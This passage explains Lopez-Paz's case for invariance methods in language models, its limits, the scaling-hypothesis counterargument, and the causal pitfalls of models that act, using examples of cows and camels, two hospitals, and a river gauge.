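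Lopez-Paz's proposal follows from his account of why IRM did not clearly beat ERM. A label such as "cow" provides only a few bits of information, so many rules could fit it. The two-level problem is also hard to solve exactly. A language model produces a long answer that may reveal the rule behind it. If a model writes that it doesn't recognize a bird but sees water and therefore answers "waterbird", the text shows the shortcut. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that this works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

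The first explanation accounts for only part of the earlier evidence, because more informative outputs would not help where the training environments do not reveal a shortcut, or where label proportions differ so much that the stable feature itself violates the constraint.

The procedure has a similar weakness, because all the prompt contexts come from one model. If the training text repeated many times that Berlin is the capital of France, the model might repeat this error when prompted to answer as a historian, a geographer and a travel agent, and the procedure would return it as invariant. Lopez-Paz recognizes that the prompt contexts of a single model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal the effects of wording, but finding errors shared by the whole training text requires other models, outside documents or experiments.

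He also warns that using too many prompt contexts may leave only an empty answer. "It depends on the patient" is compatible with almost any diagnosis, and the sketch has no counterpart to IRM's risk term that would rule out such answers. It also has no rule for deciding when an answer should vary. The legal drinking age differs between countries, so the only invariant answer is a rule that includes the country. This is closer to ICRM, which keeps the environment as an input.

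### Whether more data would be enough

A model may not need any of these methods if its training data are varied enough. Lopez-Paz calls this the *scaling hypothesis* and describes it as the main counterargument to his position. According to the hypothesis, with enough data, the training set would include every correlation in every environment, and ERM would learn which ones to rely on.

The original cow and camel example partly supports this hypothesis. If all three countries contribute equally to the training data, landscape identifies the animal correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 82% for shape, so ERM relies more on shape. But shape becomes the better clue only when the third country supplies more than 4% of the photographs. A few exceptions in a huge dataset are not enough, and a large network may memorize them. The reasoning study also supports the hypothesis, since most of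 its gain came from varied problems and not from the mask.

Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so a deployed model always works partly outside its training distribution. This is a good reason to expect some failures, but it does not show that an invariance method would prevent them.

Another reply applies even when the data cover every environment. Suppose the two hospitals contribute the same number of patients, and nothing in the input indicates which hospital a patient came from. ERM learns that a positive test means a 79% chance of disease, which is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second. More patients from both hospitals would only make the 79% more precise. The estimate is right for a new group of patients only if the group has a similar mix of patients from the two hospitals, so data from every environment do not help unless the model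 can also tell the environments apart.

A large network can often distinguish contexts by the traces they leave in the input. A patient's notes may reflect a hospital's style, and a passage of text often reveals what kind of website it came from. The network could then infer the missing information without labels, as ICRM does from earlier inputs. This solves the problem only when the relevant cause leaves a trace in the input.

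The problem becomes more serious when a model that learned to predict starts to act. A high gauge reading is strong evidence that a river is high, but pushing the needle down will not lower the water. A model that has only observed rivers and gauges may be unable to learn this. Text differs from most observational data because it includes what people have learned from experiments. Lopez-Paz quotes Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causation, who had to reconsider a proof about the limits of observational data for this reason. People also learn much of their science by reading. It is less clear whether a model that can explain why moving the needle does not change the water level will use that knowledge when it chooses an action.

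Further training where the model is deployed could correct such mistakes, especially if it includes the results of the model's own actions. But if this training only minimizes the average error on recent data, the model may just replace its old shortcuts with new ones. A more optimistic but speculative view is that shortcuts disappear as models grow, because larger models compress their data better and true causes eventually give the shortest description. This fails in the river example, where a model trained only to predict the river's level will keep using the gauge, however much data it gets from the two training environments.
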